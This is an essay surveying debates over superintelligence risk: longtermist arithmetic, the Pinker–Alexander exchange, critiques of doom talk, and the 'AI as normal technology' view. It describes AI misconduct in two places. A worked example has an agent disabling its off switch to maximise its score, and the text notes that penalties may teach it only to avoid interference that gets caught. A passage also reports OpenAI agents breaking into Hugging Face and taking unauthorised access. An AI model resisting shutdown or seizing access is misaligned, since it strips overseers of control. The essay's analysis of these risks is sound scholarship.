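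OpenAI gave its official position on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, where Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want people to keep control of their own future, so the limits would presumably apply even to a perfectly aligned system. This is a surprising proposal from an AI company, and it would be hard to carry out alone. By Ball's own argument, a company that stopped at the limit would lose business to one that didn't. OpenAI proposes shared safety standards, which would help only if its competitors, including those in China, accepted them.

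Mowshowitz thinks nobody has a workable alternative to handing over control, apart from not building superintelligence. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, hopes that aligned AI systems could help people watch and contain the others. Mowshowitz points out that even this would require limiting the rate of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to do.

Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is sensible but would be difficult to maintain. If a health minister approves every budget her AI adviser proposes because she can no longer follow its reasons, she has handed over the decision, even if it is legally still hers. To keep control, she would need to be able to refuse the advice and manage tolerably well without the adviser. Ball's imaginary managers could do neither without ruining their company.

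### What a scenario can show

A scenario can show a possible path from here to some outcome. For example, a story in which software pays people to do things is a good answer to the claim that software could never hurt anybody because it has no hands. A scenario can also suggest where to intervene. Readers of *AI 2027* may conclude that AI companies should guard their models better, because the theft of a model makes the race in the story much closer.

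A scenario can't show how likely its outcome is, and readers tend to judge an outcome more likely when they are told how it might come about. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave a probability about three times as high. It should have been lower, since relations could also break down without an invasion.

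The invasion made the story easier to imagine. The details in *AI 2027*, such as the theft, the leak and the committee vote, do the same, but each is one more thing that has to happen for the scenario to come true.

The general danger may still be large. The chance that events will follow *AI 2027* closely is tiny, but so is the chance of any other detailed story, including one in which everything goes well. The chance that people lose control of AI is the sum over all the ways it could happen. There might be few or many, and we can't tell which from one detailed story.

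### Why the numbers get so large

Longtermists think that even a small chance of losing control matters enormously, because of how many people might live in the future. Bostrom gave the best-known version of the argument in 2013. He supposed that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, with a billion people alive at any time, each living for 100 years. The number of future lives is then

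10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 10² years per life = 10¹⁶ lives.

Suppose somebody can reduce the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸. The expected benefit is 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives. By this reckoning, a reduction in risk too small for anyone to detect is worth as much as saving 100 million people. The numbers become far larger if people settle other planets or live on as software.

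One can reject this argument at its first step. Many people think killing someone is terrible but failing to create someone is not, so they don't count the 10¹⁶ people who would never exist as victims. Longtermists reply that most of us think it would be wrong to leave our descendants a ruined planet, although those people don't exist yet either. But that shows only that we should care how future people live if there are any, not that we should make sure there are a great many.

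It is also very hard to know whether an action reduces the risk by 10⁻⁸ or increases it. Suppose a donor thinks a grant for AI safety has a 51 per cent chance of lowering the risk by that amount and a 49 per cent chance of raising it equally, perhaps because the research also helps companies to build stronger AI. The expected benefit falls from 100 million lives to 2 million. If she is slightly wrong and the odds are really 49 to 51, the grant has an expected loss of 2 million lives.

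Some longtermists put the risk much higher than these tiny numbers. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a one in ten chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next hundred years. He gave one in 30 for engineered pandemics and one in 10,000 for all natural risks together. The AI figure is his own judgement, made before ChatGPT existed. He thought there was about an even chance that AI would outperform people at almost everything within the century, so his estimate implies roughly a one in five chance of catastrophe if it did. He said each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low.

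The case for reducing a risk as high as Ord's estimate hardly depends on future generations. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people now alive, cutting its probability from 10 per cent to 9.99 per cent would save 800,000 of them on average. Counting the 10¹⁶ future lives matters most to people who think the risk is tiny, or who want to know how much of its other work the world should give up to reduce it.

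### Thorstad's reply

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count and that the risk is high. He then shows that a high risk can make surviving this century *less* valuable, because people would probably not last long afterwards.

Suppose the risk of extinction is r in every century, and count only the centuries that people survive. The expected number is

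(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r.

If r is 20 per cent, that comes to 0.8/0.2 = 4 centuries. Suppose somebody removes this century's risk completely but leaves the later ones alone. People are then certain to survive this century and can expect four more after it, so humanity's expected future grows by only one century, from four to five. With a risk of 1 per cent in each century, it would also grow by one, from 99 centuries to 100.

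On these assumptions, a century contains a billion lives, and if humanity survives this one, the expected total is five billion. Reducing this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ is then worth 50 lives, instead of the 100 million in Bostrom's example. That is still a good thing to do, but a malaria charity could easily save more lives with the same money.

Longtermists answer that the risk won't stay the same. They think we live in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, in which people have become powerful enough to destroy themselves but not yet wise enough to avoid it. If humanity gets through it, the danger may fall and stay low. If the risk fell from 20 per cent this century to one in a million in each later century, humanity could expect to last about a million more centuries once it survived this one. Removing this century's risk would therefore add about 200,000 centuries to humanity's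 expected future.

The result depends mostly on how far the risk falls. If it fell only to 1 per cent, removing this century's risk would add 20 centuries, which is a lot but hardly astronomical. So longtermists who rely on this answer need a reason to expect the risk to become extremely low and stay there for hundreds of thousands of years. Thorstad doubts they have one. Settling other planets would protect people from an asteroid, but probably not from a hostile superintelligence, which could follow them.

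An aligned superintelligence might bring the risk down to one in a million and keep it there, by stopping every war and catching every terrorist. But to do so, it would probably have to be a singleton that nobody could remove, which is the sort of power that Teslo and OpenAI don't want to give it. If it turned out to have the wrong goals, people would be stuck with it for a very long time.

Thorstad has shown that a high estimate of today's danger doesn't by itself make the stakes astronomical. I would not say he has refuted longtermism, since nobody knows what the risk will be in the year 3000.

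### The TESCREAL criticism

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object to the whole movement. In a 2024 paper they grouped longtermism with transhumanism, effective altruism and four related movements under the acronym TESCREAL. They argue that these movements share members, funders and a hope of utopia through technology, and that they descend from twentieth-century eugenics. They think this hope has driven the race to build AGI and distracted people from the harm that AI companies already do, for example to badly paid workers who label data. They would rather engineers built systems for specific purposes, which people can test properly.

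They have evidence for the connections. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was a president of the British Eugenics Society. In 2002 Bostrom listed the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children among the existential risks, though he thought it unlikely. People worried about AI have also helped to fund companies whose work worries them. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million, hoping to influence its approach to safety.

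Somebody could also use Bostrom's arithmetic to excuse almost any harm to people alive now, because it implies that reducing the risk of extinction by 10⁻⁸ is worth 100 million lives. MacAskill answers that violating people's rights is wrong even for the sake of a better future. That is a good answer, but it comes from ordinary morality rather than the arithmetic.

However, the history doesn't show that the arguments are wrong. Whether a superintelligence would be controllable doesn't depend on what Huxley believed. The label also groups people who want to build superintelligence as fast as possible with people who want to stop it, such as Tegmark, or who propose delaying it until 2040. Someone who thinks the race is reckless might find more allies among longtermists than Gebru and Torres suggest.

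Torres and Tegmark's institute already agree on a good deal, including the need for public consent. In September 2026, Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accused AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technologies without people's consent. A year earlier, Tegmark's institute had called for a ban on superintelligence until the public strongly supported building it.

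## The sceptics who doubt the idea of superintelligence

Gebru and Torres mostly criticise the people who believe in superintelligence. Other critics think the idea itself is confused, or that today's kind of AI can't lead to it. Scott Alexander, the blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, and the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker argued about this in the autumn of 2026. On 20 September Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined because he thinks such debates reward zingers, and set out his objections instead. Alexander replied with his own open letter, and Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, answered at much greater length on 23 November.

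Pinker and Alexander agree on more than their tone suggests. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese report on the first letter, Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously and wants independent oversight, accountability and human control. In the satire *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) also notes that both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it. But Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three, while Pinker calls most such scenarios "preposterous".

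### Is intelligence one quantity?

Pinker thinks believers treat intelligence as an amount that rises from animals through dull and clever people to superintelligence. He sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. A pocket calculator is better than anyone at long division but can't follow a joke, so the question of how intelligent it is overall has no sensible answer.

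*Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* develops this objection. Sam Altman has written that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" behind it, so each tenfold increase in resources would add the same amount of intelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a "smart high schooler", and extrapolated that trend to AGI by 2027. Both claims require a scale on which equal steps represent equal amounts of intelligence. A list of runners in finishing order shows who was fastest but not by how much, and you can't use it to predict next year's times.

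Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that at some point models will surpass humans. He also points to Pinker's past predictions. In 2022 they both joined an argument about whether larger models would stop making silly mistakes, such as failing to add one trophy to two, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. In 2023 Pinker noted that models still couldn't work out that somebody alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. Later models handled such questions easily, and Alexander says an unreleased OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Pinker has admitted that he underestimated language models.

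Alexander adds that the models that are best at one kind of task tend to be best at the others. He cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in models' benchmark scores. This is good evidence about existing models but weaker evidence about future ones, because companies have so far improved most abilities together by training larger models on more data of every kind. A company that trained mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, might produce a system with more uneven abilities.

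His best argument doesn't require intelligence to be measured on a single scale. He mentions a spoof paper from 2017 which "proved" that machines can never be larger than people, since a thing can be tall but thin, or long but flat. Yet a cruise ship is larger than a person. Similarly, if an AI system beat every person at every mental task, it would come out ahead however the tasks were weighted. Pinker's objection applies when a system is ahead at some tasks and behind at others, as today's systems are. Alexander accepts that they are uneven, but expects them to keep improving until even their weakest skills surpass ours.

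The objection is a good reason to distrust forecasts that simply extend current trends, but a poor reason to think superintelligence impossible. *Superintelligence*, a 2016 talk that sets out the premises of Bostrom's argument, makes the second point by analogy. Before engines, someone might have thought nothing could run faster than a cheetah, but evolution had never produced anything like a motorcycle. The talk leaves open whether the cleverest possible mind is twice as clever as a person or sixty thousand times as clever. Alexander is right that nobody has shown the limit lies just below human level, though nobody has shown that it lies far above that level either.

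An AI that is better than people at everything also won't necessarily be able to do everything. For example, a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw with a careful child. How much extra intelligence helps in a war or a business depends on the problem.

### Finding things out takes experiments

Pinker's second claim is that any intelligent system can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Even the cleverest chemist can't tell by thought alone whether a new drug will damage the liver if nobody has collected the facts that would settle it.

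Greater intelligence can reduce the number of experiments needed to solve a problem, but even a superintelligence may have to wait for results. Suppose a disease has one of a million possible causes, all equally likely, and each experiment gives a yes or a no. The best possible experiment rules out half the remaining causes, so a superintelligence needs about 20 experiments (2²⁰ is slightly over a million). A researcher who tests one cause at a time needs about 500,000 on average. The superintelligence is about 25,000 times as efficient, but if each experiment takes a month and depends on the result of the last, it still needs about 20 months.

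Pinker describes believers in superintelligence as imagining a machine with "perfect omniscience", but their argument doesn't require one. Good's ultraintelligent machine only had to be better than people. Such a machine could learn a great deal from measurements people have already made, and in mathematics and much of programming a computer can check an idea in seconds. It could also do harm without new knowledge by using existing methods, such as breaking into a hospital's network.

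The objection is therefore strongest against scenarios in which AI invents a whole arsenal in a few months. It does not rule out machines that are much better than people at using existing knowledge.

### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

Pinker has long argued that being clever is different from wanting power. He thinks the two often go together in people because we evolved by competing with one another. Engineers design AI systems and needn't give them our ambitions. He has mocked the idea that "an intelligent tool will develop an alpha-male lust for domination". Readers discuss this line in *scott aaronson and steven pinker debate ai scaling*, and one complains that Pinker has missed the argument, because it doesn't rely on any such lust.

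The sceptics have in mind Bostrom's argument, usually called instrumental convergence, that almost any goal gives a system reasons to keep running, protect that goal and gather resources. Clark points out in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley* that the system needn't be conscious for this to apply.

Suppose an AI agent scores 1 if it finishes a job and 0 if it doesn't, and there is a 10 per cent chance that its operator will switch it off first. If it would otherwise succeed, its expected score is 0.9. Disabling the off switch raises that to 1, so an agent that aimed only to maximise its score would do so even if it had no fear of death.

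If its designers take off 0.2 points for disabling the switch, doing so would lower the agent's expected score to 0.8, so it leaves the switch alone. Any penalty above 0.1 would have the same effect. This is roughly Pinker's hope, that competent engineers will give a system more than one goal. But engineers have to train the penalty into a modern model rather than simply write it in, and the model may learn to avoid only the kinds of interference they catch.

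Philosophers have also tested how much the general argument proves. J. Dmitri Gallow asked what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random. He found some bias towards keeping its desires and towards choices that leave it more options later, but no general bias towards the other aims on Bostrom's list. He concluded that this supports the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. Arepo (2026) goes further in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, arguing that writers use the idea too vaguely to make real predictions, and that its best interpretation predicts the behaviour of actual AI systems badly. Arepo disputes its use to explain why OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

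Others ask whether a machine can want anything. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares dismiss the question of whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win as a matter of words. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects that the answer affects what one should predict. The objection has some merit, since Stockfish defends its king as if it wanted to win but never tries to bribe its opponent or stop anybody unplugging it. But that is because its program searches only moves on the board. An AI agent with a bank account and internet access has many more actions available, whether or not it is conscious.

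Pinker is right that a wish to dominate doesn't follow from intelligence. The instrumental argument shows that a system could resist people without that wish, but not that most systems would. Whether most would depends on how their makers train them.

Robbins reports that Pinker is also calm because AI needs chips and electricity that people supply. Alexander expects people to hand over that control themselves. Pinker's safeguard is real today, but it would weaken as AI came to run more factories and power stations.

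### Are language models the wrong route?

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. He thinks machines will eventually surpass people, but he doubts that large language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text, will do so. In 2025 he left Meta to build an alternative.

He often compares a model with a small child. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If her eyes send her brain about two megabytes a second, she has taken in

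16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes.

Yann LeCun argues that a young child has taken in about as much data through her senses as a large language model's training text contains. A person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read that text. The child has read none of it, yet she knows that an unsupported cup falls. LeCun concludes that text leaves out much of what people know about the physical world. He wants AI to learn from video and other sensory data to predict the results of its own actions, and to plan with those predictions. It would predict the broad result, such as a cup breaking, rather than the position of every fragment.

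Some of his specific predictions have held up badly. In 2022 he said that even a "GPT-5000" wouldn't learn from text that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Models soon answered that question correctly. He also argued that errors build up as a model writes. If each word had a 1 per cent chance of going irretrievably wrong, a 500-word answer would have less than a 1 per cent chance of being right (0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007). But models can notice and correct mistakes. If they corrected 99 of every 100, the chance of a correct answer would rise to about 95 per cent.

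His point about learning efficiency has held up better. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, and even a brilliant mathematical proof by a machine is little evidence that a machine could learn to drive as quickly. The newest systems also learn from images and from trial and error, so their success doesn't show that predicting text alone would have been enough.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, worries more about reasoning. In the 1990s he trained a small neural network to copy binary numbers, using only even ones, which end in 0. When he tested it on odd numbers, it still ended its copies in 0. It had learnt the pattern in its examples instead of the rule. He concluded that AI would need to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, in which programmers write explicit rules.

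In *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*, Wright tells Mounk that the school which put such rules at the centre of AI has lost. Models long ago passed the trophy test, one of Marcus's early examples, and his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* appeared shortly before the fastest progress the field has known.

But he can claim some credit for the proofs of 2026. A neural network helped to find them, and a separate program that follows strict logical rules checked them, which is close to the mixture he recommended. It is still reasonable to ask how models would perform in a situation unlike anything in their training. Neither man's argument offers much comfort to someone who fears superintelligence, because if models only lack a rule-following program or a camera, companies can add one.

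### Odds and prophecies

Pinker calls probabilities like Alexander's "moods with decimal points", according to Robbins. Michael Vermeer of RAND agrees, writing in the Los Angeles Times (*No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own*, 2026) that predictions of extinction look like quantitative forecasts but are "better understood as prophecies", because each relies on assumptions nobody can test. Vermeer and his colleagues had studied three ways AI might kill everyone: nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. They concluded that all three would require human action and that anyone attempting them would face serious obstacles, but they couldn't rule extinction out.

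This is a fair criticism of false precision, since there are no known past cases from which to calculate how often superintelligence kills the species that builds it. But someone who calls the risk negligible is also estimating a probability, and has no better method. Stating numbers at least lets two people see how far apart they are. When Alexander says one in five and another person says one in a thousand, they can look for the assumption that explains the difference.

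### Who gains from talk of doom

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the people building AI sincerely think it might wipe everyone out before 2030. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance of that happening within ten years at over 10 per cent. Philip Ball, writing in Prospect, was dismayed that journalists had shown so little interest in where such claims come from. He says the industry has spent years cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose creations no one else can understand. On this view, even a warning advertises the product, because anything that might end the world must be very powerful. Paris Marx makes a similar case in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*.

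The linguist Emily Bender objects to how the news decides who counts as an expert. She says reporters treat people in the industry with awe, whether they predict paradise or extinction, and put everyone else in a "sceptics box". She has a strong point, because building a language model gives people good reason to have views about the next model but doesn't teach them how armies hide submarines, how epidemics spread or how governments lose power, and predictions of extinction depend on all of these.

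Ball also criticises the concept of AGI as an arbitrary collection of abilities that are useful to companies and easy to measure. He says the real successes come from systems that do one thing very well, such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. This contrast soon became less convincing, because in November a general-purpose model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The definition of AGI may still be arbitrary, but an employer who wants to replace an accountant won't care whether the machine has empathy.

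The marketing explanation also fits some of the people who warn about AI badly. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that Robert O'Callahan quit a job there designing faster, cheaper AI chips because he thought AI was already advancing too fast. Mowshowitz adds that AI companies discourage their staff from discussing extinction, which they would be unlikely to do if the warnings were marketing.

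The warnings also began before there was a chatbot to sell. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, recalls hearing them from Bostrom's circle over a decade ago, when AI was "basically an abstract notion" to the public. O'Connell didn't believe the warnings, and thought the group's rationalism, taken to extremes, could amount to a kind of madness.

Some of those who give warnings do profit from them, but whether they are right has to be judged from their arguments, not their motives. If a company would warn of extinction whether or not the danger was real, its warning gives somebody who thought the risk was 5 per cent no reason to raise or lower that estimate. The same applies to sceptics with something to sell, including LeCun, whose company is building a rival kind of AI.

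Ball and Bender also complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm happening now, such as stolen work, polluting data centres and the power of a few companies. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warns that governments that write rules for "a future fantasy" will neglect existing technology.

In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. Those who read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe became more worried about that, but no less worried about immediate harms. This answers the complaint as far as readers are concerned, but the experiments didn't test Stilgoe's worry, which is about legislators, who have limited hours in which to write laws. Some measures, however, would address both catastrophe and immediate harms. For example, an independent inspector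 who can examine a company's models could look for racial bias and for signs of deception.

### What a responsible sceptic can claim

Williams thinks a responsible sceptic must not deny what AI systems can already do, predict confidently that progress is about to stop, or assume that human abilities depend on something no machine could reproduce. Marcus's claim that deep learning is hitting a wall fails this test, as does dismissing what language models can do by calling them "stochastic parrots", the phrase Bender and her colleagues made famous. Williams counts Pinker among the responsible sceptics.

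He admits that believers have often forecast AI capabilities better than their critics. A scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, about AI up to 2026, has held up surprisingly well. But he thinks a sceptic can reasonably dispute the speed and scale of what believers expect. Most of the objections in Pinker's letters that survive Alexander's reply support doubts of this kind.

Williams's starting point, that events on this scale hardly ever happen, needn't lead to a tiny probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sceptic starts with a 1 per cent chance of a transformation within ten years, then judges recent AI progress to be 20 times as likely if the transformation is coming as if it isn't. Her odds rise from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about 17 per cent. She still thinks the believers are probably wrong, and she could consistently oppose a twenty-year ban on superintelligence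 as too burdensome. But that chance is easily enough to justify less burdensome measures, such as the independent oversight that Pinker wants.

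## The view that AI is a normal technology and will spread slowly

AI could keep improving quickly and still change most people's lives slowly. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades, because people and organisations need that long to put it to use.

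When Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a normal technology, they mean that it is a tool people can keep under control, rather than something like a new species. A normal technology can still have large effects. They count electricity and the internet as normal, and the journalist Derek Thompson notes that on their view it is also normal for a new technology to create bubbles and powerful monopolies. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that "normal" is the wrong word if AI will gradually take over much of human work. That is a fair complaint about the label, but Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on the word.

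### Four stages between a discovery and its effects

In Narayanan and Kapoor's causal theory, a new capability affects society only at the end of a long chain of steps, each limited in speed. Narayanan divides the chain into four stages in his World Bank slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
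| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users | Unreliability, and the need to learn from real use |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms |

If most laboratories work on one method, they will improve it quickly but may miss a better one. Turning a method into a product is slow because a system that does well on tests may not be reliable enough for real work. AI can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different. If an AI assistant gets 95 of 100 legal citations right, the lawyer still has to check all 100, because she doesn't know which five are wrong.

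Products also improve through use. Self-driving cars took decades, partly because engineers had to find out what went wrong on real roads and couldn't safely put thousands of unproven cars there. Narayanan thinks AI has already learnt most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. If so, slow adoption would also slow invention. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, examines what follows if nobody can develop AGI without real-world use. A company that could develop it in its own data centre would not face this limit.

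Early adoption takes time because people who have access to a tool do not always use it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) report in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that nearly a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day.

Adaptation is the least predictable stage, because many people have to coordinate changes in what they do. Air traffic controllers, for example, still work with mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay. A controller can't modernise the system alone, however good the new software is.

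### Why factories took forty years to use electric motors properly

The electric motor is the standard example of slow adoption. In a nineteenth-century factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Long shafts wasted power, so owners packed the machines close together on several floors. A single broken gear could stop production.

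Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, and factory owners could buy electric motors in the same decade. But as Cal Newport describes in *On the Dynamo and Email*, many at first just replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but changed little about how the work was done.

The economic historian Paul David showed that electricity spread slowly. According to his figures, cited in Fat Tail Daily's *Mind the Gap* (2026), electric motors provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical drive in American factories in 1899 and took roughly two more decades to reach half. Only 3 per cent of homes had electric light in 1899. David (1990) wrote that an observer in 1900 could have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

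In the 1920s factories began to give each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order they were used, stop one for repairs without stopping the others, and move into lighter, single-storey buildings. According to the World Economic Forum's *The latest technology isn't enough* (2019), electrification brought no notable gains for more than three decades, until just before 1920.

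The owners who waited had a sound financial reason. Suppose a new factory costs $100,000 and its owner borrows at 5 per cent. Rebuilding early costs her $5,000 a year in interest. If separate motors would save her only $3,000 a year, she should wait until the old building wears out. If factories last 40 years and their ages are evenly spread, half of them will wear out within 20 years.

But if the motors would save her $10,000 a year, she should rebuild at once. The delay depends on how much a technology saves compared with the cost of reorganising around it, and that ratio may differ between AI and electricity. The IMF (2025) notes that the gains from computing arrived faster than those from steam. David himself warned in a longer 1989 paper that the parallel between dynamos and computers had many limitations if taken literally.

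### Capability is different from power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "superintelligence" conflates capability, which is how well a system does tasks, with power, which is how much it can change the world. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they use this distinction to reject the idea that superintelligent AI would make human labour superfluous.

Suppose an AI system knows how to run an electricity grid better than any engineer, but can only send suggestions to the engineers who run it. The system is very capable but has little power, while a much cruder program that opens and closes the switches has a lot. People can therefore limit the danger from a capable system by limiting what they connect it to. They can restrict the files it can open, keep a log of what it does, and require a person to approve large payments. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that controlling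 AI without aligning it doesn't seem particularly hard.

That now looks too optimistic. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and gained access nobody had given them. Better security might have stopped them, but the incident shows that a capable system can sometimes get power for itself. People may also give it power voluntarily, as the managers do in Dean Ball's imaginary company.

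Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that biology fixes what people can do. People today can do far more than their distant ancestors because they have better tools and knowledge, and AI is another tool. They predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests or at forecasting geopolitical events, especially if the forecasters work in teams with simple automated tools.

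The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks both predictions are already failing. The forecasting prediction is hard to settle, because a team with access to the best AI could copy its forecasts and at least match it. A fair test would have to fix in advance which tools the team could use.

### Directing and checking the machines

Before the Industrial Revolution, most people worked with their hands, and afterwards many operated machines that did the physical work. Narayanan expects a similar change in mental work. He thinks most tasks will consist of telling AI exactly what to do and controlling how it does it. An accountant might spend her morning explaining to the AI how a client wants its costs divided, and her afternoon checking entries it has marked as doubtful.

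Narayanan uses radiology as an example of how badly outsiders can judge a job. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously do better within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan says the reason doesn't seem to be that anyone has identified something radiologists do better than AI, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

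theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, replies that nobody has explained why AI couldn't do any given thing a person can, including managing other AI systems. A company could pay people to let it record them doing the work, then train its next model on the recordings. If that succeeded, checking would be one more task for machines.

Even if people kept the job of checking AI's work, few of them might be needed. If one accountant can supervise 20 AI agents that each do the work of one accountant, a firm with 100 accountants needs only five for the same work, and would need 20 times as much work to keep all 100. Narayanan and Kapoor have good reasons to expect human supervision in the coming years, but these don't show how many people will be needed to do it.

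### Resilience or non-proliferation

Non-proliferation policies try to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands, for example by licensing developers or banning the release of powerful models that anyone can copy. Governments can also try to build resilience, which is society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents. For example, hospitals can fix software faults faster, companies that make DNA to order can check their customers' requests, and health officials can watch for new diseases.

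Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to non-proliferation. They argue that non-proliferation concentrates power in a few companies and governments, and makes shocks more sudden when they occur. For example, if only three companies have powerful models and a thief publishes one, everyone else faces it without the experience they could have gained had weaker versions been in general use.

But an attack needs only one capable user, so slow average adoption offers little protection against it. Slow adoption may even make things worse, because a criminal can start using a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital has to find the money, test the changes and train its staff. If AI finds a fault in software that 1,000 hospitals use, and each month a tenth of those still at risk fix it, about 530 will still be at risk after six months (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53).

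The forum version of *AI is Not Normal Technology* treats biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk. Temporary limits on who can use a model would give defenders time to prepare, so restricting access and building defences can support each other. In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, with Rishi Bommasani, said they favoured a broad range of defences centred on resilience.

"AI as Normal Technology" opposes drastic measures against superintelligence, arguing that these would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal. It describes its forecast as the median outcome and doesn't give probabilities. If taken literally, this means there is about an even chance that things will go faster than it predicts. Someone who accepts the forecast could therefore still want some precautions in case they do.

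### Their answers to AI 2027 and self-improvement

*AI 2027* came out two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. When the *AI 2027* team asked the pair what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would be pretty much like 2025. They won't give a similar scenario for 2035 or 2045 because they think the result depends heavily on what people and institutions choose to do.

They have some evidence that effects on society are harder to predict than the technology. They call Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about AI itself "eerily accurate", but say his predictions about its social effects were mostly wrong in direction, as he has conceded. This supports their emphasis on what happens after a model's release, but it doesn't show that the effects will be slow, since an unpredictable effect can also come early.

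On recursive self-improvement, they argue that most limits on what AI can do lie outside the AI. Even if a model redesigned itself overnight, clinical trials and new laws would still take time. In 2025 they claimed that their framework would hold even if AI learnt to improve itself, though they admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case.

They have since given that exception more prominence. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He still maintained that nothing a company could achieve in its laboratory would suddenly put everybody out of work. He hoped for a "co-superintelligence" of people and AI.

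In November the two men and Bommasani founded a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say they take recursive self-improvement seriously and want early warning of it. They plan to test regularly whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In the first tests, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

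They also criticise people who find a bottleneck and stop thinking. They want to know, if clinical trials delay new drugs, whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and how regulators might work faster. The length of the delay is therefore partly a matter of choice. If the reformers succeed, the useful effects of AI will arrive sooner than the theory otherwise predicts.

### Does software need a rebuilt factory?

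The electric motor is an imperfect guide to how fast AI will spread because a software agent can often use the same email, spreadsheets and passwords as the employee it replaces. If it fits into an existing job, the company doesn't have to rebuild anything. New companies can also organise themselves around AI from the start.

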